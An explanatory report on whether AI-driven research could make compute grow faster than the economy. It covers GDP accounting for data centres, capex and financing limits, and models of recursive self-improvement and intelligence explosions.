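# Compute growth and economic growth if AI speeds up its own research

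## What do compute growth, economic growth and recursive self-improvement mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn and run on specialised chips in data centres. The computing power of the chips in operation, called "compute", multiplies from year to year. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. The world economy grows by a few percent a year. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025.

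AI has begun to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code that staff merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It adds that people still choose which problems to work on. If the trend goes far enough that AI speeds up its own improvement, compute and output (the total value of what an economy produces) might both grow faster, but the two need not move together.

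Compute and the economy already diverge in one sense, because compute triples each year while the economy grows by 3 percent. They would diverge in a stronger sense if the gap between their growth rates also widened. Whether that would happen depends on which quantities one compares.

### Chips, dollars and capability

Compute is a stock, the amount in operation on a given day, while yearly additions are a flow. Analysts usually count compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip (H100e), so a newer chip with twice the computing power counts as two. A chip that Nvidia has sold may sit for months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

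The total stock of computing power and the amount added each year can grow at different rates. New installations in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, while the stock tripled. According to an October 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. After a surge like that of 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold, the stock can grow faster than additions for a while because there are few older chips relative to new ones. If additions kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and few chips were retired, the stock's growth would settle at the same rate.

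Spending grows more slowly than either. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital expenditure (capex), which covers chips, data centres and power supply, by about 70 percent a year. Price-performance, the computing power that one dollar of hardware buys, has improved by about 30 percent a year. A buyer whose budget grows by 70 percent in a year therefore gets about 2.2 times as much new compute as the year before (1.7 × 1.3). Comparing compute growth with economic growth thus exaggerates how fast resources are shifting to AI.

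Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency run from 1.5 to 10 times, so effective compute is much less certain than a count of chips.

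Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by training compute also assumes that better algorithms and more chips can substitute for each other. Historically, the gains from algorithms have been larger at larger scales of training. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further algorithmic progress doesn't raise capability unless training compute also grows. Effective compute is therefore convenient for accounting but a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

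### One data centre in the accounts

A company's revenue is what its customers pay it. Its value added is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for inputs, and gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added inside a country. Statisticians usually calculate GDP as domestic spending plus exports minus imports. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for changes in prices.

In an invented example, a cloud company in the United States spends $7 billion on a data centre in one year. American builders and equipment makers receive $2 billion of it. The other $5 billion buys 100,000 chips, already installed in servers, from an assembler abroad at $50,000 each, and each chip has the computing power of two H100s. The company switches everything on at the end of December. In the second year it builds nothing and rents the machines to an AI company for $3.5 billion, which is about $2 per H100e per hour.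 The AI company sells $5 billion of chatbot subscriptions to American households.

| Quantity | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure | $7 billion | $0 |
| Addition to compute | 200,000 H100e | 0 |
| Stock of compute at year's end | 200,000 H100e | 200,000 H100e |
| AI company's revenue | $0 | $5 billion |
| US value added | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Recorded in US GDP | $2 billion | $5 billion |

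The $2 billion figure is too low. It counts only the American construction, because the $5 billion of imports cancels the spending on chips, but part of each imported chip is American work. In an example with the same $50,000 price, Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) assigns $20,000 to foreign manufacturers and server makers and $30,000 to Nvidia's design. Statisticians should record that $30,000 as an export, but they do not, because Nvidia sells the finished chips overseas and no foreign buyer pays separately for the design. For 100,000 chips, the omission comes to $3 billion. Taiwan correctly leaves the same value out of its own accounts, so it is missing from world GDP as well. Epoch AI estimates that US growth over the past year was understated by about 0.3 percentage points as a result.

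In the second year, the $5 billion of subscriptions counts once in GDP. Adding the revenues of the AI company and the cloud company would give $8.5 billion, but this would count the rent twice, because the subscription price already includes it. If law firms had bought the subscriptions instead, the $5 billion would have been a cost to them, and GDP would have risen only if the firms, or workers they no longer needed, produced something extra. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, trace this sequence for real data centres. They calculate that, at the prices and utilisation rates of the time, the services of new data centres could soon add about as much to US GDP as the investment had.

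Construction adds to GDP growth only while spending on it rises. If the cloud company built an identical data centre in the second year, investment would stay level and add nothing to growth. Economists at the US Federal Reserve estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The boost would have been larger if net imports of computers and parts had not subtracted 0.45 points.

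If the AI company discovers algorithms in a third year that do the same work with half the compute, its effective compute doubles while its chips and capex stay the same. Revenue may not change either. If the company halves its price and households buy twice as much, they still pay $5 billion, and only real GDP rises, provided that statisticians record the price cut.

### From self-improvement to explosion

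In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, extended the argument in the 2000s and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived mathematical conditions under which AI-driven automation would accelerate economic growth. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built one of the first formal models of how quickly AI progress might accelerate, and centred it on compute.

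People use Yudkowsky's phrase "recursive self-improvement" in several ways. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet. A much looser definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, includes almost everything since the dawn of humanity. A workable definition between these two is AI systems doing AI research, so that each gain in capability helps to produce the next. Recursive self-improvement in this sense has already begun, but how strong it is remains an open question.

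Full automation of AI research means that AI does all the work that human researchers used to do. It may arrive later than the ability to automate, because regulation or slow adoption could lead a company to keep its researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and compute stop growing. In Cunningham and colleagues' strict definition, an intelligence explosion means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

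Good went straight from the self-designing machine to the explosion. A single equation shows how the step can fail. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and hold the stock of chips fixed. A standard way to write the pace of research, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, is

dS/dt = L^λ × S^(1−β)

where L is research labour, λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Now let AI do all the research. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, L grows in step with S. Put S in place of L, write b for β − λ, and the equation becomes

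dS/dt = S^(1−b)

The exponent 1 − b is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. Here, making software one percent better raises the pace of improvement by 1 − b percent. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−b), so as software improves, growth slows if b is positive and speeds up if b is negative. With S starting at 1, the solution is S = (1 + bt)^(1/b), or e^t when b is zero. The table shows how long each doubling of S takes, in arbitrary units of time.

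| b | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | Growth rate falls towards zero |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Steady exponential growth |
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | Infinite at time 2 |

AI does all the research in every row. When b is positive, better software supplies more AI researchers, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of researchers. S still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When b is negative, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the threshold in plain language as whether doubling the research effort, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the quality of the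 algorithms. In the equation, it does if λ is at least as large as β. In a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop is below the threshold for now but strengthening.

Even if b is positive, research could speed up sharply on the first day and only then begin to slow, if a company could suddenly run a hundred times as many AI researchers as it had people. A negative b would not make progress infinite, because b need not stay constant. Code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. If AI speeds up only some of the algorithms that a model needs, the others come to account for most of the compute it uses. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore need not end in an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for an acceleration that sustains itself for a time and then stops.

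### Three loops and three gaps

With chips fixed, the equation describes only the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI. In the hardware loop, better AI improves the design and manufacture of chips, which yields more compute for AI. In the economic loop, better AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic loop can run through a country's GDP or a single company's revenue. The loop through company revenue is clearly under way, and it could speed up AI progress without much visible change in GDP.

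The software loop would widen the gap between effective and physical compute without needing new chips, and it would not necessarily raise economic output. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the "narrow" capabilities useful for finding better algorithms can accelerate while the "broad" capabilities that raise economic output do not. Even if broad capabilities improve, total output can be limited by a weak link, which is a task that improves slowly and cannot easily be replaced.

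AI revenue can outgrow GDP simply because it started from almost nothing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even $30 billion is only about 0.03 percent of world output. Some of this revenue is money that customers would otherwise have spent on other things, so GDP rises by less than the company's sales do.

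The gap between physical compute and GDP is the widest, and the one money constrains most directly. It could narrow if economic output accelerated too. Growth whose rate keeps rising is called explosive growth, and it requires much more than good AI researchers. Without explosive growth, compute can keep multiplying only through better price-performance or a larger compute investment share, which is AI capital expenditure as a fraction of economic output. Epoch AI expects that expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product.

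## How long can spending on compute outgrow the economy?

AI capital expenditure is almost 1 percent of world output, so it has some room to grow. At the recent pace, it would reach 10 percent in about five years, though the companies doing the spending would run short of cash well before then. A slower rise could continue for decades, but it would add far less compute each year than the AI industry is used to.

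### Compute and spending in late 2026

New computing capacity from chip sales doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's October count. Growth may have slowed somewhat since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. Total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, the total sold will rise from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to more than 50 million by the end of 2026.

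Spending has lately grown faster than its 70 percent trend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the accounts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, include Oracle as well and compare the total with the US economy:

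| Year | Capex of the five companies | Growth on the year before | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $155 billion | | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 51% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 69% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 98% | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 44% | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The shares are rough, because the companies report their worldwide spending, including on warehouses and offices unrelated to AI. But Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that capex increasingly understates AI investment as cloud companies rent data centres built by others. Smaller builders add a little more, with xAI and four specialist cloud providers spending about $38 billion in 2025.

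Counting only investment inside the United States gives a lower share. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts spending on data centres, computers and networking equipment at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom. Since official statistics don't separate AI servers from office computers, Epoch AI projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending forward and attributes any spending above it to AI. The result would be too high if companies had also bought more ordinary computers, and too low if they had bought fewer.

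Analysts have been underestimating AI capex. The Next Web (2026), using figures from Reuters, reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The estimate of 44 percent growth in 2027 could therefore also be too low. If it is right, the growth rate will fall by more than half in a single year, but spending will still grow many times faster than the economy.

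### The growth identity

Because AI spending is a share of output, the new compute that the world buys in a year is a product of three terms:

new compute = output × compute investment share × price-performance

The growth of a product is easiest to handle in log rates, which are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, because log rates add up exactly:

growth in compute purchases = growth in output + growth in the compute investment share + growth in price-performance

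Output here means output in current prices, since companies buy chips with current dollars. Suppose output grows by 5 percent a year, while capex grows at its trend of 70 percent and price-performance at 30 percent. Capex's share of output then grows by a factor of 1.62 a year (1.7 / 1.05).

| Term | Yearly growth factor | Log rate | Part of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 1.05 | 0.05 | 6% |
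| Compute investment share | 1.62 | 0.48 | 61% |
| Price-performance | 1.30 | 0.26 | 33% |
| New compute | 2.21 | 0.79 | 100% |

About three-fifths of the growth in new compute comes from AI taking a larger share of world output, and that share cannot rise forever. Economic growth contributes very little. If the share stopped rising, compute purchases could outgrow output only through gains in price-performance. They would grow by about 37 percent a year (1.05 for economic growth × 1.3 for price-performance) and double every 27 months instead of every nine.

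The calculated growth factor of 2.2 is lower than the 2.5 Epoch AI observes in chip sales. The most likely reason is that the 70 percent trend covers everything the cloud companies build, and the part unrelated to AI has probably grown slowly. With price-performance improving by 30 percent a year, a 2.5-fold annual increase in purchases implies AI spending grows by 92 percent a year, in which case the share is rising faster than in the table.

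Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that computing equipment accounts for only about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and real estate and power infrastructure for the rest. Cheaper chips don't make a building cheaper, but newer chips need less power for the same work, so a building with a given power supply can support more compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in power capacity during 2025 while their computing power roughly quadrupled, so each megawatt supported about a third more compute. As long as energy efficiency keeps improving at that pace, 30 percent a year is a fair figure for whole data centres too.

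A more serious concern is that H100 equivalents measure a chip's peak computing power, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also depend on other properties of the hardware. Epoch AI's index of agent performance implies that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew 2.6-fold. One year is too short to establish a trend, but if the difference persisted, the useful work a dollar buys would grow much faster than 30 percent a year, and a constant share would slow the industry down less.

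How soon spending on AI infrastructure becomes an implausibly large share of world output depends mostly on how fast that spending grows. If it starts at 1 percent of output and grows by 70 percent a year while output grows by 5 percent, it reaches 10 percent of output after ln(10) / ln(1.62), or 4.8 years. Annual spending would then be 12.6 times its starting level. The next table gives the same calculation for other growth rates, with the resulting growth in new compute.

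| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth factor of new compute | Years to 2% of output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% | Years to 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | 1.6 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 14.6 | 20.3 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 92% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

A moderately faster economy hardly changes these dates. If output in current prices grew by 10 percent a year instead of 5, spending that grows by 70 percent a year would reach a tenth of output after 5.3 years rather than 4.8. For the world to buy 2.5 times as much compute each year while spending a constant share of output on it, output would have to nearly double annually (2.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.9).

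Cheaper chips could keep compute growing at its current rate without spending outgrowing the economy, but price-performance would have to improve 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Sellers could also accept lower margins, but this would help only once. If Nvidia gave up the $30,000 it receives from a $50,000 chip in Epoch AI's example, the same budget would buy 2.5 times as many chips, which equals one year of compute growth at the current rate.

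### After spending stops growing

The stock of compute would keep growing for years after spending went flat. If purchases have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, the latest year's purchases make up 60 percent of the stock, so buying the same amount again increases the stock by 60 percent. The flat budget also buys 30 percent more computing power each year as chips improve. The table starts from a stock of 100 and retires chips after six years, the useful life Google gives for most of its servers in the results that Fitzgerald quotes.

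| Years after spending goes flat | New compute that year | Stock | Growth of the stock | Stock if chips stop improving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 150% | 100 |
| 1 | 78 | 177 | 78% | 159 |
| 2 | 101 | 277 | 56% | 217 |
| 3 | 132 | 405 | 46% | 274 |
| 4 | 171 | 567 | 40% | 324 |
| 5 | 223 | 765 | 35% | 360 |
| 6 | 290 | 995 | 30% | 360 |

Retirements matter little at first, because the chips being retired date from years when the industry bought very few. After six years of flat spending, the world would have ten times as much compute as at the start. The growth rate of compute would fall from 150 percent to 78 percent in the first year, but the amount added each year would keep rising. If price-performance also stopped improving, the stock would still grow to 3.6 times its initial size before retirements caught up with purchases.

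### The leading labs' headroom

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can increase their compute faster than the world's total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total and Meta about a tenth, but both also used their chips to select advertisements and posts, and Google rented many of its chips to cloud customers. The five companies' frontier labs together probably had less than half of the world's compute. All of these estimates are tentative, especially for how much of Google's and Meta's compute went to their frontier labs.

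OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the rest of the industry. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the global stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80 percent within five. Their room to outgrow the global stock would run out sooner if Google, Meta or xAI were expanding as quickly.

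The two labs would also reach 80 percent of the world's stock of compute sooner, in a little over three years, if they still quadruple theirs each year while the world's stock grows at its latest rate of 2.6-fold a year instead of threefold. Epoch AI's November figures show no slowdown at either lab. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has been growing about threefold. However, spending overstates the growth in compute when rents rise, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

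Once the labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To sustain fourfold annual growth, global capex would then have to grow by a factor of 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1, each year. It would rise from 1 percent of world output in 2027 to 25 percent in 2030 if output grew by 5 percent a year. Epoch AI concludes that continued scaling at the labs' recent pace would require an "economic transformation", in which AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

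That conclusion holds for fourfold growth but gives little reason to rule out slower growth. Epoch AI itself expects no sudden halt around 2029, because flat spending still adds to the stock of compute and companies can train new models on the compute they have. A lab can also move chips from serving customers to research, though it loses revenue by doing so. But a few companies could no longer quadruple their compute every year while the global industry grew more slowly.

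### Cash flow and debt

Capital may become scarce long before output does, and Cunningham and colleagues list it with power and economic growth as a possible constraint on compute. The cloud companies paid for the first years of the boom mostly out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing. Epoch AI finds that the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by about 23 percent a year since 2023, compared with 70 percent for their capex. On those trends, capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

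The results for that quarter fit the projection fairly well. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). For the four companies that Fitzgerald follows, free cash flow over the past twelve months was still positive at $62 billion, but it had fallen by 70 percent. Epoch AI's trends implied that capex would overtake operating cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet reached that point early partly because of a European fine and stocks of chips that it intends to sell.

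The companies' profits can still rise while their cash runs down, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But if the companies had to pay for everything out of operating cash flow, and that cash flow kept growing by 23 percent a year, their spending could grow no faster. New compute would then grow 1.6-fold a year, and spending would take almost 15 years to rise from 1 to 10 percent of world output. Faster growth in AI revenue, which Epoch AI's extrapolation does not account for, would relax this limit.

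Borrowing also relaxes the limit, at least for a time. The Bank of England estimates that large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which lenders regard as relatively safe. The cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as future lease payments and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion.

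If spending and operating cash flow kept growing at their current rates, the need to borrow would grow much faster than either. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. If both started at $800 billion and followed Epoch AI's growth rates, the shortfall would be about $380 billion after one year, $1.1 trillion after two and $2.4 trillion after three. The last figure is eight times the 2026 bond issuance and nearly two-thirds of what all investment-grade companies now raise from bonds in a year.

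Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure. Lenders have since committed nearly that much to the project. Most of it, $34.5 billion, goes to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can have the chips sold if the rent stops. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion. Five data centre projects raised another $15.2 billion in a similar way, with Google backing the rent.

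These deals show that a young company can obtain far more compute than it could buy with its own money, but they are weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Most of the lenders relied on Broadcom or Google to absorb part of the risk, and Google's free cash flow has since turned negative, while its future purchase commitments have reached $924 billion. Guarantees also cost little only while customers keep paying. If several large customers missed payments at once, the guarantors would take heavy losses just as the chips held as collateral fell in price.

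The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread. It adds that the demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. Higher rates would make further borrowing for data centres more expensive. The Bank expects financing needs to rise again in 2027, so it does not treat the limit as already reached. Debt can probably finance another year or two of rapid spending growth, but three more years at 70 percent would need either much higher revenue or a bond market that lends mainly to AI.

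### Past booms and the limits of output

Earlier investment booms give a rough idea of how much of its output a country will put into one technology. US investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, according to Wachter and Wachter. The five companies' capex was just below that level in 2025 and will far exceed it in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will complete data centres with 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Including work on later projects, spending would total $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would be larger than the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications.

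Even this record boom implies that spending growth slows sharply. An average of 3.63 percent of GDP over eight years adds up to 29 percent of one year's GDP. If the first three years follow Wachter and Wachter's figures, they account for 7 of those 29 points, and the remaining five years average 4.4 percent. If spending instead grew by 70 percent a year from 2027 onwards and GDP grew by 5 percent a year, spending would reach 5.5 percent of GDP in 2028 and 38 percent in 2032. The comparison is rough because one source covers five companies' worldwide spending and the other covers construction in the United States, but the gap between 4 and 38 percent is far too wide for this to change the conclusion.

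The other things a country has to pay for limit AI spending more firmly than past shares do. Wachter and Wachter project that all private fixed investment in the United States, from houses to factories, will be about 18 percent of GDP in 2027, and AI already takes almost a fifth of it. A 38 percent share of GDP would be more than twice that total. Americans would have to consume much less or borrow far more from abroad, and other investment would have to shrink. Some of this displacement has begun. Furman (2026) points out in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that when AI adds demand to an economy at full employment, the central bank keeps interest rates higher, which holds back housing.

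The data centre boom has so far added little to the economy that pays for it. Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the US economy with and without the boom, and finds that it has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6 percent, but a fall in share prices could undo the additional effect. The simulation excludes productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but are still small.

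Investors must expect much larger gains, or they would not be spending so much. Wachter and Wachter use this reasoning to infer expected productivity gains from capex. In their model, the investment planned for 2027 is worthwhile if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7, which would add 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. If further jumps of the same size followed, the addition could be as high as 58 points. These estimates show the gains that would justify the spending, but companies can be wrong to expect them.

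Even the highest of these figures would postpone the limit only briefly. If world output were suddenly 58 percent larger, spending that grows by 70 percent a year would reach any given share of output about eleven months later. A gain of 5 percent would delay it by about five weeks. For spending on compute to keep growing at its present rate, output would have to grow much faster every year.

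## Can AI research accelerate without more compute?

Limited funding may soon slow the growth in chips, but better software could still make AI more capable. The feedback loop in which AI improves its own software probably isn't strong enough yet to keep research accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. A rough calibration puts it at a little over half the necessary strength, but the data are poor and the loop is getting stronger.

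### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues assign an elasticity to each step of the loop: from research effort to better algorithms, from better algorithms to a more capable model, and from the more capable model back to research effort. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than one:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

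The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run when research effort rises by 1 percent. In the earlier equation for software quality, it equals λ/β. The other two factors in that equation multiply to one when AI does all the research, but researchers have to estimate them too while people still do much of it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and experimental compute of the leading labs. Each doubling of research effort has therefore come with about one doubling of efficiency, which is a return of one.

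The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining scores from many tests of AI models into a single scale. Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points (6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm). If better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does, doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds 4.5 points. For the feedback loop between better AI and faster research to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or add about 15 percent per point (1 / 6.5). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

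The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic engineers surveyed in early 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies hadn't clearly shown any gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16). The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. At that strength, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by 48 percent, less than the 100 percent required.

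The result is very sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress. The next table keeps the 9 percent response and assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

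Published estimates include all three rates, and at the highest one the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort had also grown tenfold a year, the return would be back to one.

The fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also needs chips, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't quadruple research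 effort.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the response over those nine would have been about 15 percent, which is at the threshold.

The calibration also leaves out a second route. Better algorithms for running models let the same chips run more AI researchers, and in an extension of the model this can push the total above one even when the main loop alone stays below it. A METR experiment suggests this route is weak for now. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per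 1 percent gain in speed. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of how quickly newer agents would hit the same limit.

### If AI does all the research

A feedback loop that is too weak to keep AI research accelerating today could become strong enough once AI can do all of the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that a company with such an AI could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Whether research kept accelerating after that initial jump would depend on the return to research.

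Eth and Davidson compare the speed of software progress in several fields with the growth in research effort behind it, and conclude that the return on that effort is probably greater than one, with a range of 1 to 4. Central estimates from other work run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.9 for language models. These figures are consistent with the calibration for today's loop, which uses a return of one. In that calibration, the loop falls short because AI still adds too little to research effort.

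Counting researchers is a crude way to measure research effort. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and divides research into tasks that AI either can or can't do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on them. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up research, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of AI researchers over more tasks.

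Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed to run AI on a given task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff have grown by a factor of 2.4. Measured by efficiency, the return to research is therefore 1.07, barely above the threshold of one.

The capability side looks much stronger. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He infers from the range of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Software progress alone then shrinks the human-only share of research by 69 percent a year, and 28 percent would be enough. This result assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its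 horizon and that real research tasks resemble METR's in length. Short tasks that are hard to specify or check would weaken it.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, since the ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80 percent of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Measuring that growth rate well would therefore do more to settle the question than measuring everything else in the model.

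### Experiments need chips

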